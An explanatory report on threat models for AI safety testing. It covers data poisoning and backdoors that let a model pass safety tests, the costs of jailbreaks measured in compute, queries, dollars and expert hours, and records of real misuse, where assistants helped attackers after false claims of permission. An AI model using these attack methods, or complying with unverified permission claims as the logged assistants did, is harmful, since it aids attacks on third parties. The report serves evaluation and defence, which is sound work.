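For some attackers, these demands conflict. State-of-the-art elicitation will get more out of the model than a novice seeking help with a biological weapon could, while the public state of the art may be too weak to represent a state team with unpublished methods. Under the "at least" wording, a company should use the stronger test even for the novice. The result will be closer to the highest success rate than to the average, so the company should not present it as what a typical novice would achieve.

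According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also decide whether the risks they find are acceptable, using risk tiers with built-in safety margins. One way to build in a margin is to specify the hours and money an attacker has, which must be done first, and then give testers more, such as twice the hours or ten times the money.

The limits that developers report are often technical settings. Future of Life Institute's examples include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. Few attackers would stop after five tries, so a developer that reports pass@5 should explain what kind of attacker would be limited to that number.

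### Access in practice

Researchers can overestimate or underestimate attackers' access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and compared their answers with what published attacks assume. About a third of the participants let outsiders send inputs to a system and see the outputs. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the data, model, inputs or outputs.

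Evasion attacks alter an input so that a model misjudges it. Some require access to the model's internals as well as the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of participants reported systems that allowed both. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement for internal access, the share rose to 34.6%, an increase of about eightfold from changing one assumption about the attacker.

Researchers had also been improving attacks for query limits that are rare in practice. Of eleven published evasion attacks that work without seeing inside the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. More commonly, participants allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (also about 16%).

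These percentages may not apply to today's chatbots, because Grosse and colleagues turned away people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Theirs is a convenience sample too, recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and Slack groups. Still, the pattern is a reason to write the access entry for a specific product. An attacker on a public chatbot can keep asking until the money or the accounts run out, but the same person may be unable to send any queries to a bank's internal model.

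### Counting poisoned documents

A badly chosen unit does the most damage when setting limits on data. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data that a model learns from. They may be trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass a safety test by refusing every request in it, and still comply when the trigger is present.

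Grosse and colleagues drew on a survey of earlier research in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of their own participants said outsiders could access their training data, although others used public data that an attacker might tamper with. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers overestimated what attackers could do. For large language models, even 0.1% of the training data is an enormous amount of text, which might suggest that poisoning becomes impractical as models grow.

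That conclusion depends on measuring the attacker's data as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings, including some on half or double the usual amount of text.

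The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this with an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study assumed. Each poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
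|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attacker who needs to plant only 250 documents, the number that was enough in the experiment, is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. An evaluator who instead set the requirement as a percentage of the training data would assume that attacking the largest model takes about 155,000 documents, some 620 times as many. Few evaluators would call an attacker who could plant that many realistic, and they would probably leave poisoning out of the test.

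A second set of experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and tried to make it switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

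The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it does not suit every threat model. A subtler backdoor may take more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get documents collected and past any filters. If each planted document has a probability q of reaching the training data, the attacker needs to plant about 250/q documents on average. With q at 10%, that is 2,500 documents, still far below 155,000. The data entry in a threat model should therefore give the number of documents planted and an estimate of how many reach the training data.

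### Fine-tuning budgets

Fine-tuning raises the same problem of units, and there are two different kinds of attacker to consider. One, perhaps a contractor, slips examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. The other downloads an open-weight model and controls the whole fine-tuning process.

The number of poisoned examples is again the best measure for the contractor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, while poisoned examples taught it to comply whenever the trigger followed the request. They varied the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The Llama models rarely complied with harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary test set would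 have revealed few problems.

Limiting this attack by training steps would mismeasure the contractor's effort. Souly and colleagues trained once through the data in batches of 32, so training takes about 31 steps with 1,000 ordinary examples and about 3,125 with 100,000. The second attack takes a hundred times as many steps but no extra work from the contractor, because the company supplied the ordinary examples and paid for the computing.

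For someone who owns a copy of the model, steps and computing power are real costs, but they can be very small. A standard approximation for the number of operations in training is

C ≈ 6·N·D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each make 5 million tokens, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in ten minutes. At this size, a test that allows only a few dozen steps can't defend the limit by pointing to the price of computing.

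Suitable training examples may be the tighter limit on an attacker, depending on what the attacker wants the model to learn. To teach a model to stop refusing, an attacker needs examples of compliance, which don't have to contain rare knowledge. To teach it something it doesn't know, such as details that its developer removed from the training data, the attacker needs accurate text about it. A novice could not write such text or recognise mistakes in it. A single budget for "fine-tuning attacks" doesn't separate these two goals, so a model could look safe because the testers had the wrong examples rather than too few.

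The attacker's budget should also include skill. Fine-tuning often fails with the first settings, and each new attempt takes time. If a tester tries fifty combinations of settings and reports only the best, the result reflects a more persistent attacker than the computing cost of one run suggests. Testers should report the number of runs along with the number of examples and steps.

A conclusion can change abruptly with the attacker's budget. If Souly and colleagues had stopped their poisoning tests at 100 documents, all four sizes of model would have looked resistant, but all four were vulnerable at 250. The safest practice is to test several budgets and publish the result for each, so that readers with a different attacker in mind can find the result that applies.

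### Three profiles

The table combines these factors for a novice, a criminal group and a state team. Entries marked "judged" come from RAND's definitions, which rest on expert opinion. Those marked "measured" are numbers supported by an experiment, and those marked "assumed" are illustrative choices that an evaluator would have to justify or replace. The computing row shows how much processor time the whole budget would rent at an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour.

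| | Novice | Criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One person, several days (judged) | Ten people, several months (judged) | 100 people, a year (judged) |
| Money | $1,000 (judged) | $1 million (judged) | $10 million, plus existing infrastructure (judged) |
| Skill | Can follow instructions; no training in security or science (assumed) | Experienced in hacking (judged); hires other experts (assumed) | Several security and intelligence professions (judged); scientists in the relevant field (assumed) |
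| Access | A chatbot, through two accounts (assumed) | Public services, through hundreds of accounts (assumed) | Intercepted communications (judged); possibly stolen weights (assumed) |
| Data | Published jailbreaks (assumed) | Private jailbreaks (assumed); 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor (measured, up to 13 billion parameters); can get them into training data (assumed) | As for the criminal group, plus secret technical data (assumed) |
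| Computing | 400 processor-hours (assumed) | 400,000 processor-hours (assumed) | 4 million processor-hours (assumed) |

Very little here is measured, and the one experimental number comes with an assumption about whether the attacker could use it. The entries based on judgment come from work on theft, so they describe people who break into companies. People who misuse a chatbot may have different resources. The novice is a little weaker than RAND's OC1, who has some professional security knowledge.

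The novice's $1,000 would more than cover FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but only with FAR.AI's toolkit or a similar one. Without one, a person who can only follow instructions would probably get nowhere. Whether a toolkit is available therefore matters more than whether the novice has $500 or $2,000, and an evaluator who isn't sure should run the test with and without one.

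A profile also needs to include the expected number of such attackers, because many weak attackers can be as dangerous as one strong team when a single success is enough to cause the harm. RAND rates the feasibility of a single operation and points out that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of operations. If a thousand novices try independently and each has a 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99%.

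The state team is the hardest to imitate, since few evaluators can employ a hundred specialists for a year. Common Criteria suggests a partial solution by treating resources as substitutes, so that expertise or equipment can make up for time. An evaluator with ten testers and a month could give the testers things a state would have to work to get, such as the model's weights or a full description of its filters. If the testers still fail, that is some evidence that a larger team without those advantages would struggle too, though nobody has established how many months of work having the weights would save a state.

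## Measuring what an attack costs in compute, queries, dollars and hours

To judge whether a novice with $1,000 and a few days can break a model, an evaluator needs to know what resources the attack requires. Researchers have measured these in arithmetic operations, requests to the target model, dollars and hours of expert work. The measures often rank attacks differently, because an attack that needs little of one resource may use a lot of another.

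### Compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of running a model. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about

C ≈ 2·N·L

operations. They add up the operations for generating the target's reply, judging it, and running any second model that rewrites the request. Gradient search costs much more per try, because each try tests 128 small changes to the prompt on the target itself.

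The result is a risk-compute curve. For each point, they set a limit on the number of tries, such as four, and attack every request in a benchmark until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit. They record the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the average number of operations used per request. Other limits, up to ten tries, give the other points. The compute-to-50%-risk is the average number of operations per request at the smallest limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If it succeeds on fewer than half within ten tries, the compute-to-50%-risk is infinite.

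*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) had already compared attacks by their total operations. It also limited how unnatural an attack's text could look, since a simple filter can catch gibberish.

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose ten small open-weight models to vary one thing at a time. Four are successive training stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, and three are different sizes of Qwen2.5. The other three are a pair of models, one with extra safety training and one without, and a model used as a target for attacks prepared on another model. They attacked the models with gradient search, rewriting by a second model, and ready-made templates, using the requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and ran everything ten times. The two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, but JailbreakBench borrows some of its requests from HarmBench,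 so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The table gives their HarmBench results for Tulu3-DPO, the version of Tulu 3 trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A TFLOP here is a trillion operations.

| Attack | Success within ten tries | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 52% | 521.2 TFLOPs |
| Rewriting by a second model | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs |
| Ready-made templates | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |

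Rewriting has the highest success rate, but it takes about twice as much compute as templates to reach 50%. An attacker limited to ten tries should prefer rewriting, and one short of compute should prefer templates.

Few attackers would be that short of compute, however. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform 79.9 TFLOPs in a fifth of a second. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about a hundredth of a cent, and even gradient search would cost only about a tenth of a cent. The real runs took longer, with Ehghaghi and colleagues needing three to ten hours on one graphics processor to run gradient search on 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. They acknowledge that counting operations leaves out delays such as moving data in and out of memory.

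The absolute numbers also need some caution. Based on the reported average text lengths, one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model should take more than 30 TFLOPs, nearly all of it for the judge. Yet the reported total for templates to reach 50% on the untuned version of Tulu 3 is 9.2 TFLOPs, less than a single attempt should take. If the published totals leave out judging, including it would add the same amount of compute to every attempt. The gap between rewriting and templates would then narrow, and might even reverse. An attacker could read the replies instead of using an automated judge, but that takes time.

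Comparisons between models also need to account for model size. Gradient search took 20 times as much compute to reach 50% on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, which Ehghaghi and colleagues present as greater resistance. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each try takes about 15 times as many operations. Extra tries would therefore add only about a third more compute. Templates took only 2.8 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest.

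Comparing versions of Tulu 3 avoids this problem, because they are all the same size. The version trained only on example answers was the hardest to break, and each of the two later training stages made templates cheaper:

| Version of Tulu 3 | Templates: success within ten tries | Templates: compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 50% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
| Then on pairs of answers | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
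| Then on tasks with checkable answers | 90% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

A developer who tests only the final version would not notice that an earlier one was safer. The 50% threshold can also hide differences. On the version trained on example answers, gradient search succeeded on 31% of requests and rewriting on 42%, but both are scored as needing infinite compute because neither reached the threshold. The full curve of success rate against compute is more informative. For the Qwen3 pair, the curves for rewriting cross, so which model looks safer depends on the attacker's compute budget.

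Ehghaghi and colleagues defend counting operations by arguing that the count can be converted into dollars, energy or processor time, so attacks should rank the same in any of these units. This works if the attacker rents all the computing at one price. But someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays the developer's prices for the target's replies and may run the rewriting model at home for almost nothing. The developer also can't see operations on the attacker's own machine, while each request to the chatbot gives it a chance to notice the attack. Outsiders usually can't count a closed model's operations, because its developer seldom publishes its size.

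### Queries

Anyone can count requests to a closed model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same budget of requests to the target model and compared how often they succeeded. Every reply counted toward the budget, including refusals, blocked replies and replies the attack used for practice. The researchers argue that requests are the resource attackers can least rely on having, since companies limit how fast people can send them and may suspend accounts that send harmful ones.

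In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, the leading attack changed as the budget grew. They tested two attacks on a small Llama model: TAP, in which a second model searches through branching rewrites of a request, and Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies until one works. After five calls per request, TAP had the higher success rate, at 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%.

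The table shows results for five of the 11 attacks, averaged over five models: two from the Llama 3.1 family, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o. The requests come from HarmBench. PAIR is the rewriting method that Ehghaghi and colleagues used.

| Attack | Success within 100 calls | Average calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewriting, then embedding in a scenario) | 98.7% | 3.9 |
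| CodeAttack (eight ready-made templates) | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N (random alterations) | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 60.8% | 47.8 |

The templates beat PAIR here, although rewriting beat templates on Tulu3-DPO. The two comparisons used different templates, so "template attacks" is too broad a category for a single cost estimate. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests to the small Llama model on the first call. More complicated attacks are also not necessarily better. He et al. found that Best-of-N, which needs no second model, had a higher average success rate than every automated attack that needs one, except ReNeLLM.

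The average number of calls flatters attacks that often fail, because He and colleagues stop counting at 100. Suppose an attacker has many harmful requests and gives up on each after 100 calls. The average number of calls per success is then

calls per success = average calls per request / success rate.

On GPT-4o, Best-of-N averaged 64.2 calls per request and succeeded on 54.5% of requests, or 118 calls per success. TAP needed 32 calls per success, and ReNeLLM needed about 4.

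ReNeLLM makes fewer calls to the target by making more calls to the attacker's own model. It rewrites a request, checks whether the result still looks harmful, and often rewrites it again before sending anything. He and colleagues therefore report the attacker's own calls separately, and they found that no automated attack needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate they checked. With a limit of 20 calls to the target, TAP made an average of about 50 calls to its own model per request, and ReNeLLM about 19. A patient attacker with a good computer and only one account would accept more calls to their own model in exchange for fewer to the target, while someone with hundreds of stolen accounts and no computer might not.

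The best attack also depends on the target. With 20 calls per request, TAP succeeded more often than ReNeLLM on GPT-5 (50% against 31%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43% against 21%), but ReNeLLM did better on Gemini 3.1 Pro (54% against 12%). CodeAttack's templates, which were effective on the older models, succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% to each of the other two. Part of that drop may come from a change of requests and judge. Even so, an attacker who doesn't know which attack suits a model has to use calls to find out. A test that gives each attack a fresh budget doesn't count those calls.

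A call count also assumes that the attacker knows when to stop. In the work by He and colleagues, an attack ends as soon as their judge detects a success. A novice asking about chemistry may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct, and could keep going after a correct one or stop after a wrong one.

Nor did He and colleagues simulate account bans, although bans are one of their reasons for counting calls. A simple way to include them is to give each call an effective price of

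p + b·a,

where p is the developer's charge for the call, b is the probability that the call gets the account closed, and a is the cost of a new account. With invented values of 2 cents, 5% and $10, a call costs 52 cents, nearly all of it for replacement accounts. The 118 calls that Best-of-N needs per success on GPT-4o would then cost about $61 instead of $2.36. The probability of a ban is hard to find out from published work, but it may matter more than any price list. He and colleagues also note that calls leave out the length of each message, the cost of writing templates by hand, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

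### Dollars

An evaluator can compare dollar costs directly with an attacker's budget. Timm and colleagues estimated these costs for FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026, using four commercial models. They started from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The rest modify an attack: 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of transforming text or media, and 6 scripted follow-up messages.

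These techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways, so the testers drew samples. A program assembled 1,000 variants, spreading them evenly over the core strategies and choosing everything else at random. One experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, assembled another 500, also spreading them evenly over the core strategies but favouring additions that tend to work.

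Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical questions reviewed by specialists, and half stated a harmful aim outright. Running every variant on every request to all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team discarded weak variants early, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
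|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, a variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing this stage, and one that works on 20% has a 6% chance, so the funnel should have discarded few universal jailbreaks.

The automated judging may have excluded more universal jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. These error rates may well differ for the strongest variants, but if they held, the formula for judge errors given earlier implies that a variant would have to truly succeed on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. One that truly succeeded on 90% would score only about 69%. The leaderboard would then undercount universal jailbreaks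 and overstate what they cost.

#### The cost formula

The formula describes an attacker who takes variants from the pool in random order, tests each one briefly, and then tests the promising ones thoroughly until one proves to be universal. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = c × [K₁ + s·(K − K₁)] × (n / W) × D.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Average price of one attempt, from the text processed and the developer's prices |
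| K₁ + s·(K − K₁) | Average attempts per variant: K₁ = 8 for the brief test, and K = 103 in total for the share s that pass it |
| n / W | Variants the attacker goes through before finding a universal one: n is the size of the pool, and W the number expected to pass both tests |
| D | A penalty for working variants that resemble each other, equal to 1 if they are all distinct |

The 103 attempts are enough to distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. W gives less weight to marginal variants. A variant that succeeded on 90% of requests gets almost full weight, one that succeeded on exactly 75% gets about a third, and one that succeeded on 50% or less gets none.

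In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of variants pass the brief test, 20 of 1,000 are expected to pass both tests, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per variant and tries 50 variants, so the attack costs $0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $48. Without the brief test, each variant would take 103 attempts and the attack would cost about $386. FAR.AI's own estimates show proportionally similar savings. For the median domain, skipping the brief test raises the cost from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

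The penalty D is harder to justify. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variants of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. But an attacker who draws variants in random order will find one of the ten just as quickly whether or not they resemble each other. Similarity would matter if blocking one idea let the developer stop all ten, or if the attacker drew from a different pool, but the formula's description of the attacker includes neither condition.

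#### What the prices mean

These are the formula's results for an attacker who uses the brief test:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14.2k |
| Biological | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14.2k |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14.2k |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14.2k |

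They differ from the headline prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are the testers' total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, apparently calculated in the same way. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by that simple average, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four in which the testers found anything. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks are closely related or only just pass the 75% threshold, and the formula gives less weight to both kinds. Anyone who quotes a price should therefore say how it was calculated.

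The launch post overstates one result by describing the $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's variants.

The entry ">$14.2k" marks a case where the testers found no universal jailbreak. W would then be close to zero and the cost close to infinite, so they set W to 3, because if a pool like this one held three universal jailbreaks on average, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. They can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 random variants are universal, and they use that rate to calculate the $14,200 lower bound.

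This figure is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 3 in 1,000 variants were universal, someone who tried 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. If no variant in the whole space works, the search will fail however much the attacker spends. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a method outside the 67 techniques or adapts to the target's replies.

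The $14,200 limit is also a poor basis for comparing well-defended models. It is the same for all four models, although their prices per attempt presumably differ. It barely changes if the attacker skips the brief test, while the other prices change a lot. The limit seems to reflect the size of FAR.AI's search more than any property of Claude or GPT.

A larger search could raise it. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 "A100e" GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost more than $1.75 million, which is over a hundred times FAR.AI's limit and exceeds RAND's budget for a ten-person criminal operation. A developer can therefore test against much richer attackers than an outside group can, but others can use the results only if the developer publishes them.

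Skill changes the prices considerably. Of the expert's 500 variants, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. A random searcher would try about 16 variants on average to find one that works, while someone drawing from the expert's pool would need one or two. However, the prices don't include the expert's time.

The rank correlation of 0.93 between the two pools suggests that cheap random testing can at least show where an expert would succeed. The correlation covers only ten combinations of model and domain, all from the two models that broke, so it can't show where an expert would find a weakness in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both pools also used the same 23 core strategies in equal proportions, so some agreement was to be expected.

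The largest omission from these prices is the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, since they apply to an attacker who already has it. If building such a toolkit costs F and m attackers share it, each pays F/m plus the cost of the search. If F were $10,000, an attacker working alone would pay $10,058 to break Grok 4.5 and $10,278 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about 2%. If a thousand attackers shared the toolkit, each would pay $68 or $288, a roughly fourfold difference. The gap between the models therefore matters much more to someone who downloads a finished tool than to someone who has to write one.

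### Hours

Unlike FAR.AI's fixed attacks, a skilled person can study a model's refusals and invent something new. Timing such a person shows how long an attack takes, even on models that resist every attack on a list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used this kind of timing to produce the figures mentioned earlier, 10 minutes and 7 hours. These are the times an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, roughly a 40-fold increase. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the earlier model, but the expert had to develop a new attack for the later one. The new attack worked about as well as the old one had on the earlier model.

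This comparison is uncertain because AISI reports only one time for each model, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. For a rough check, assume that an expert has a constant chance of success in every minute of work. If both models were equally hard to break, the probability that the later one would take at least 42 times as long would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%, so the later model probably was harder to break. But under the same assumption, a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600, so the factor of 40 is only a rough estimate. Having several experts work separately on each model would give a much better one.

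The increase also applies to a narrow set of requests. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI found similarly large differences between developers, and open-weight models were jailbroken quickly. An evaluator should therefore not use the time for biological misuse to estimate the time for, say, fraud.

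The time also depends on what counts as success. For the comparison between the two models, AISI counted a high rate of compliance and did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. In another comparison in the same report, it required answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which should take longer to achieve. Developers and attackers also disagree about what a jailbreak is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Whether the model was broken that quickly therefore depends on whose definition is used.

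The time an expert needs to develop an attack is a poor guide to how long other people would need. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no number. Multiplying the expert's time by a fixed factor would be a mistake, because many novices might never succeed. But a novice who obtains the finished jailbreak may need only minutes to use it.

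Converting hours into dollars with a wage may understate what an attack would cost a criminal. At an assumed $150 an hour, which a legitimate tester might charge, 7 hours cost $1,050, roughly the novice's whole budget in the profile above. A criminal would have to find a capable person willing to help with a biological weapon, and might pay much more or find nobody. Converting hours into Common Criteria's points hides the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours, since both fall within the first day and score zero for time.

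AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no second edition of the trends report. It includes an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left this technique out of their tests and class it among methods that need an expensive search against the live target. Such a tool lets an expert replace some hours of work with queries and money. If AISI's next expert times are shorter, its testers could have had better tools rather than faced weaker safeguards, so a published time should come with a list of the tools the expert used and what they cost to run.

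## What known attackers have done with AI systems

A tester can't tell from an attack's price whether anyone would choose it. To estimate the average success rate over expected attackers, the tester also needs to know what share of them use each method. Evidence about these shares comes from records of real misuse, such as logs that attackers left behind, accounts that AI companies closed, and investigations of break-ins.

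### Prompt logs that attackers left behind

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store logs of prompts on the user's machine. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published a study of logs from people who seemed to be using these tools for attacks. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the researchers got the logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

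The researchers found that most of the time, the attacker falsely claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some attackers split a job into parts that looked harmless separately, or stored a claim of permission in the assistant's standing instructions to avoid repeating it. These methods take a few minutes and almost no money, so the cost of searching for a universal jailbreak would hardly have mattered to these attackers. The claims worked partly because professional security testers make many of the same requests honestly.

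The cases differ a lot in how much the model resisted and what the attacker achieved.

| Attacker | Skill, as judged from the logs | Resistance from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a network of hijacked Android TVs | Little understanding of programming | Repeated objections, after it had supplied the basic tool | Seemed to control nearly 2,000 devices |
| Bulk mailer | Experienced with email, weak at programming | Objected, then reversed itself after one unverified claim | A working platform with constant faults |
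| French-speaking thief of passwords and keys | Novice-to-intermediate programmer, intermediate operator | Unknown, as no conversation survives | Took data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |
| Brazilian security tester, possibly legitimate | Junior to intermediate | Refused some requests and carried out similar ones | Tried about 1.9 million passwords without success |
| Spanish-speaking cryptocurrency thief | Not rated | Refused, so the attacker changed to a model without safeguards | Copied a database of more than 1,300 users |

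The Android case shows how a per-request success rate can mislead. Suppose the model complies with the first five requests in a conversation and refuses the next five. A tester who scores each request separately reports a success rate of 50%, although the attacker already has the tool. A test case for this kind of attacker has to cover the whole job.

Cisco Talos does not report how many logs or attackers it studied, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a share, and the findings don't justify giving plain false claims most of the weight in a test set and encoding none. The number of attackers also matters for the finding about encoding. If the logs came from 50 independent attackers and none used it, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of similar attackers do. With ten attackers, the limit would be 26%. Cisco Talos also couldn't always tell attackers from honest bug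 hunters, and at least one person it describes appeared to be a legitimate researcher working within a company's rules.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

An AI company can count its misusers more systematically, but only those it catches. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques grouped under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data.

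They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics. The table shows some of the most common uses and one of the least common.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
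| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of the people in Anthropic's sample wanted help preparing an attack, and few used the model to make decisions inside a network they had already entered. Attacks on cloud systems were also less common than their importance in ordinary cybercrime would suggest. The crowd workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study never asked for harmful code. A high share of malware is expected in Anthropic's sample because it contains only cyber cases, but the difference still shows that the crowd workers' attacks represent this group poorly.

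About 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands and edit files. Most safety test sets cover a different kind of product, and the best-known curated sets consist of single chat messages. To represent these attackers, a test set needs cases in which the model acts over many steps.

Weights based on these counts still depend on whether the unit is an account or an observation. Moving between machines, for instance, appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations, so its weight changes about ninefold. Neither number is a share of requests. There are about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique about once per account. Someone who requested malware 500 times would then count the same as someone who requested it once. To estimate the success rate over all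 malicious requests, a company would need to count requests.

#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. A person who builds working malware but has no known victim therefore still gets a substantial score, which is useful for deciding whom to investigate. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such components instead, so a zero in one makes the total zero.

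The risk score measures how concerning a case is, and the researchers say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A tester can use it to decide which cases deserve extra attention. But weighting cases by score would make the test set reflect what Anthropic worries about most rather than what attackers usually do.

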